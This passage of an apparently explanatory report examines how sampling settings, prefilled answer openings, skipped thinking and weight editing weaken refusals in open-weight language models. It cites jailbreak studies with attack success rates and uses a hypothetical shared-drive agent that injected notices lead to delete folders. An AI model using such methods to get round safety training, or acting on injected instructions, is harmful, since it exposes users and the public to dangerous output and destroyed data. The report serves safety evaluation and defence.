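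| DeepSeek V4 Pro on the user's hardware | Any; 1.0 recommended | Any; 0.95 recommended for agents, 1.0 otherwise |

The route can determine whether a harmful act is possible at all. Suppose the shared-drive agent ran on Kimi K2.6, with the logits from the first example. On Moonshot's API with thinking on, "delete" would have a 9% chance, because a top-p of 0.95 wouldn't remove it. At EmpirioLabs' defaults, the lower temperature would raise "keep" and "move" to 96% combined, so a top-p of 0.9 would remove "delete". But a customer there could raise the temperature to 1.99, which would give "delete" a chance of almost 19%.

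Moonshot AI is unusual in stating why it fixed the settings. After it released an earlier model, K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores, and Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to misused sampling settings. The stated reason is therefore quality. Safety would make less sense as a motive, since anyone Moonshot restricted could run the model on another server. Moonshot's example shows that concern for quality alone can lead a company to fix the temperature, though OpenAI and Anthropic may have had other reasons.

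In 2025, DeepSeek's hosted reasoning model returned an error when a customer requested logprobs, according to *DeepSeek API*, Apidog's copy of the documentation. Secrecy is an equally poor explanation for this older rule, because DeepSeek had already published the weights of its reasoning model R1, from which anyone could compute logprobs. The same API offered a trial version of prefilling, which OpenAI doesn't allow.

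Moonshot also tries to get other hosts to enforce its restrictions on settings. It offers a free program that sends a host both permitted and forbidden values and checks that the host rejects the forbidden ones. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes a version with 55 test requests. Tencent Cloud lists Moonshot's fixed values for the Kimi models it serves, while EmpirioLabs would presumably fail the check. Moonshot plans to publish hosts' results on a leaderboard, which gives them a reason to comply but doesn't oblige them to. A developer worried about misuse could ask hosts to reject prefilled answers in the same way, but this wouldn't affect users who run the model on their own hardware.

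### Safety that depends on the default settings

The suspicion that safety training fits only a model's default settings goes back to *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), by Huang, Gupta and colleagues. They sampled answers from open models in different ways and found that the overall success rate of attacks depended on the sampling method. An overall rate can't show whether a particular prompt is safe only at the defaults, but a later search by Lin and colleagues identified 30 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that safety training is "narrow" as well as shallow.

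They also ran their search on eight models with default or near-default settings (temperature 0.6 to 1.0, top-p 0.6 to 0.95). The search found a harmful answer to 95% of the prompts for Vicuna 1.5, an early open model, but to only 7% for Llama 2 7B. Within a family, it found harmful answers to fewer prompts for larger models, with 24% for Llama 3.1 8B and 13% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Many developers test attack prompts with greedy decoding, which can badly understate the danger. On Qwen 3 8B, 13% of prompts from one published attack method succeeded under greedy decoding, but the search found a harmful answer to 47% of them. Some of the answers that greedy decoding missed were improbable, so an ordinary user might rarely see them, but someone with the weights can run the same kind of search.

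### Prefilling on current open-weight models

Prefilling is the more serious weakness, and model size does not protect against it. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models with 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used 23 kinds of prefilled opening, with five versions of each for every request. They also sent each request 115 times without an opening, to match the number of attempts with one. An answer counted as harmful only if two judge models, neither of which saw the opening, both rated it as substantial help.

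With the most effective kind of opening, GLM-4.7 gave a harmful answer to 74% of the requests for at least one of the opening's five versions. The figure was above 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. When success with any of the 23 kinds counted, the rate was close to 100% for nearly every model.

These percentages are much higher than the chance that a single attempt produces harmful output. If each attempt had only a 4% chance of success, 115 independent attempts would produce at least one harmful answer 99% of the time. The effect of prefilling must therefore be measured against the runs without it. In those runs, DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests harmfully at least once, so prefilling could add little. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more consistently, but prefilling removed most of that advantage.

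Thinking before the answer gave some models partial protection against prefilling. GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests when the prefilled text was put into its thinking, and to at least 99% when the text replaced its thinking. A provider can make a hosted model always think first, but a person with the weights can skip that step. Skipping it lowered the model's accuracy on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points from 96.2%. That loss offers little protection, because many harmful questions need facts more than reasoning. An opening tailored to the model also succeeded on 92% of the requests and lowered its mathematics accuracy by only 4.8 points.

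In several other models, the harmful text appeared in the thinking, and the final answer was often a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as harmful, which is right for open-weight models because the user can read everything the model writes. Someone using an API that hides the thinking would have seen only the refusal.

The study leaves some doubt about how useful the answers would be, because the requests were fairly general, language models judged the answers, and nobody checked the technical content. The study also predates DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. But Struppek and colleagues found the weakness in every model they tested, including the most resistant, so each newer model should be tested before anyone assumes it is safe.

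### Changing the weights

Users of open-weight models can also change the model itself. Qi and colleagues showed how quickly fine-tuning can remove refusals. A provider that sells fine-tuning can inspect the examples or restrict the training, but neither precaution applies to someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights.

In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) rank fine-tuning above control of the output probabilities because its effects go deeper and last longer. They base this ranking on a review of earlier attacks, not a direct comparison.

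Struppek and colleagues made a limited comparison between prefilling and editing a model's weights to stop it refusing. They took versions of three models that other people had edited in this way, and sent each request five times without a prefilled opening. The edited versions gave harmful answers to 78% of the requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 92% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98% for GPT-OSS-120B. These figures were about the same as for the original models with all 23 kinds of opening.

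GPT-5.2 judged pairs of harmful answers, one from prefilling and one from a version of the model with edited weights, on detail and clarity. It preferred the prefilled answer in 87% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but the edited model's answer in 86% and 92% for the two Qwen models. Prefilling can therefore be as harmful as changing the weights, at least for some models.

Changing the weights still seems to give users more freedom than choosing the settings, because one person can edit a model and publish it for everyone else. Anyone who downloads the edited version gets a model that rarely refuses, whatever settings they choose. Training the original model to stay safe at every temperature and after every prefilled opening would not prevent this. It would mainly protect people who never meant to remove the refusals, such as a company that picks an unusual temperature for its agents without knowing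 how it affects their safety.

### Whether copies fail together

Copies of an open-weight model may fail on different inputs because users choose different settings, write different prompts and fine-tune the model in different ways. Fine-tuning could have the largest effect, because it can change which inputs are dangerous. Suppose 1,000 companies run the shared-drive agent under greedy decoding, and 10% of notices make it delete a folder. If all the agents have the same weights and read the same notice, there is a 10% chance that every one of them deletes a folder.

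Now suppose the companies are split evenly among ten fine-tuned versions, each with its own unrelated 10% of dangerous notices. An average notice still causes 100 deletions, but only about one notice in 7,000 makes more than half the agents fail. However, 65% of notices now cause at least one version to fail. Real versions inherit much of their behaviour from the same original weights, so their dangerous inputs will overlap, and the risk of mass failure will lie between one in 7,000 and one in ten.

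Shared defaults reduce this variety. Many developers publish a small settings file with the weights, and vLLM applies the sampling values in it unless the user overrides them. Modular uses the user's own values if there are any, then those in the file, then its software's defaults. Hosts also use the file. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* refers customers to it, and for Llama 3.3 70B it contains a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. A developer can therefore set the default temperature for many users but cannot enforce it.

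A default can also override a setting the user thinks they have chosen. The default settings file for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, set top-k to 1. On a vLLM server that applied the file, the model always output the most probable token, whatever temperature the user requested. Many unrelated servers were therefore running copies of the model with greedy decoding, where the correlation between copies is highest.

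The more users keep such a file's values, the more alike their copies behave. Suppose the file for the shared-drive agent's model sets greedy decoding, and everyone who changes it chooses T = 1. If a notice has a 60% chance of causing harm at T = 1, about 920 of 1,000 copies fail when 80% of users keep the file's values, and about 680 fail when 20% do.

When a hosted model fails, its provider can fix it for all customers in one update, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish new weights and hope that users install them. A company with a fine-tuned version may have to repeat its own training first. This delay also keeps a faulty update from reaching every copy at once.

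### Judging a model by its worst setting

A developer can't withdraw weights once people have copied them, so the useful moment for testing is before release. The test should cover the settings that users will be able to choose, including prefilled openings and skipped thinking. Let r(s, x) be the chance of a harmful answer to request x at settings s. There are two ways to define the worst case:

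one setting for all requests = max over s of [average over x of r(s, x)]

a new setting for each request = average over x of [max over s of r(s, x)]

The second figure can never be lower than the first. If one setting makes the model fail on half the requests and another makes it fail on the other half, the first figure is 50% and the second is 100%. The results for Qwen3-Next Thinking show a similar gap. The most effective general kind of opening succeeded on about 32% of the requests, but for 75% of them, at least one of the 23 kinds succeeded. An attacker can change the settings for every request, so the second figure is the right one for deliberate misuse. A deployer usually keeps one setting, so the first figure is an upper limit for accidental failures.

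Testing every combination of settings requires many samples and can give misleading results. Ten values each for temperature, top-p and top-k make 1,000 combinations, so testing each one 300 times takes 300,000 samples. Even if the true harmful-output rate were 1% for every combination, at least one would almost certainly produce nine or more harmful answers by chance, an apparent rate of at least 3%. A developer should therefore test the worst combination again with fresh samples before reporting its rate.

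A developer with access to the weights can store the logits for a given answer. These don't depend on the sampling settings, so the developer can then calculate the answer's probability at any temperature, top-k or top-p without running the model again. This covers only harmful answers the developer has already found, and other settings may lead the model to produce different ones.

A worst-case figure can be misleading because the worst setting may be one that nobody would use. At very high temperatures, for instance, the text can become too incoherent to help anyone. The developer should therefore report how capable the model remains at its worst setting. The developer should also report the rates at both the worst and recommended settings, because most accidental harm will probably happen near the recommended settings, but a determined attacker will look for the worst.

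Developers can also train for robustness. Latent adversarial training and training on interrupted harmful answers have both given good results, but only on small models and in tests that covered a few settings. Such limited tests can mislead. A developer who had tested GPT-OSS-120B with openings only in its thinking would have reported 25% and missed the 99% result.

### What open access makes possible

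Most of the measurements used to argue for restricting hosted models were made on open-weight models. Providers of hosted models can use these findings to look for the same faults in their own systems. If every developer had kept its weights private, outsiders would know much less about why prefilling attacks work or how training could prevent them.

Open-weight models also limit what restrictions on hosted models can achieve. If a hosted model refuses a request, the user can turn to an open one, so the restrictions matter most for harms that only the hosted model is capable enough to help with. Struppek and colleagues judged in February 2026 that open-weight models were still less capable than the best closed ones, but thought the gap might narrow.

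A careful deployer can use the same freedom to make an agent safer. With the weights, the deployer can use log-probabilities as warnings and set low temperatures, which customers of Fable 5.2 cannot do. The deployer can also rerun a safety test on exactly the same model a year later, while Fable 5.2 customers can use the same model only as long as Anthropic offers it.
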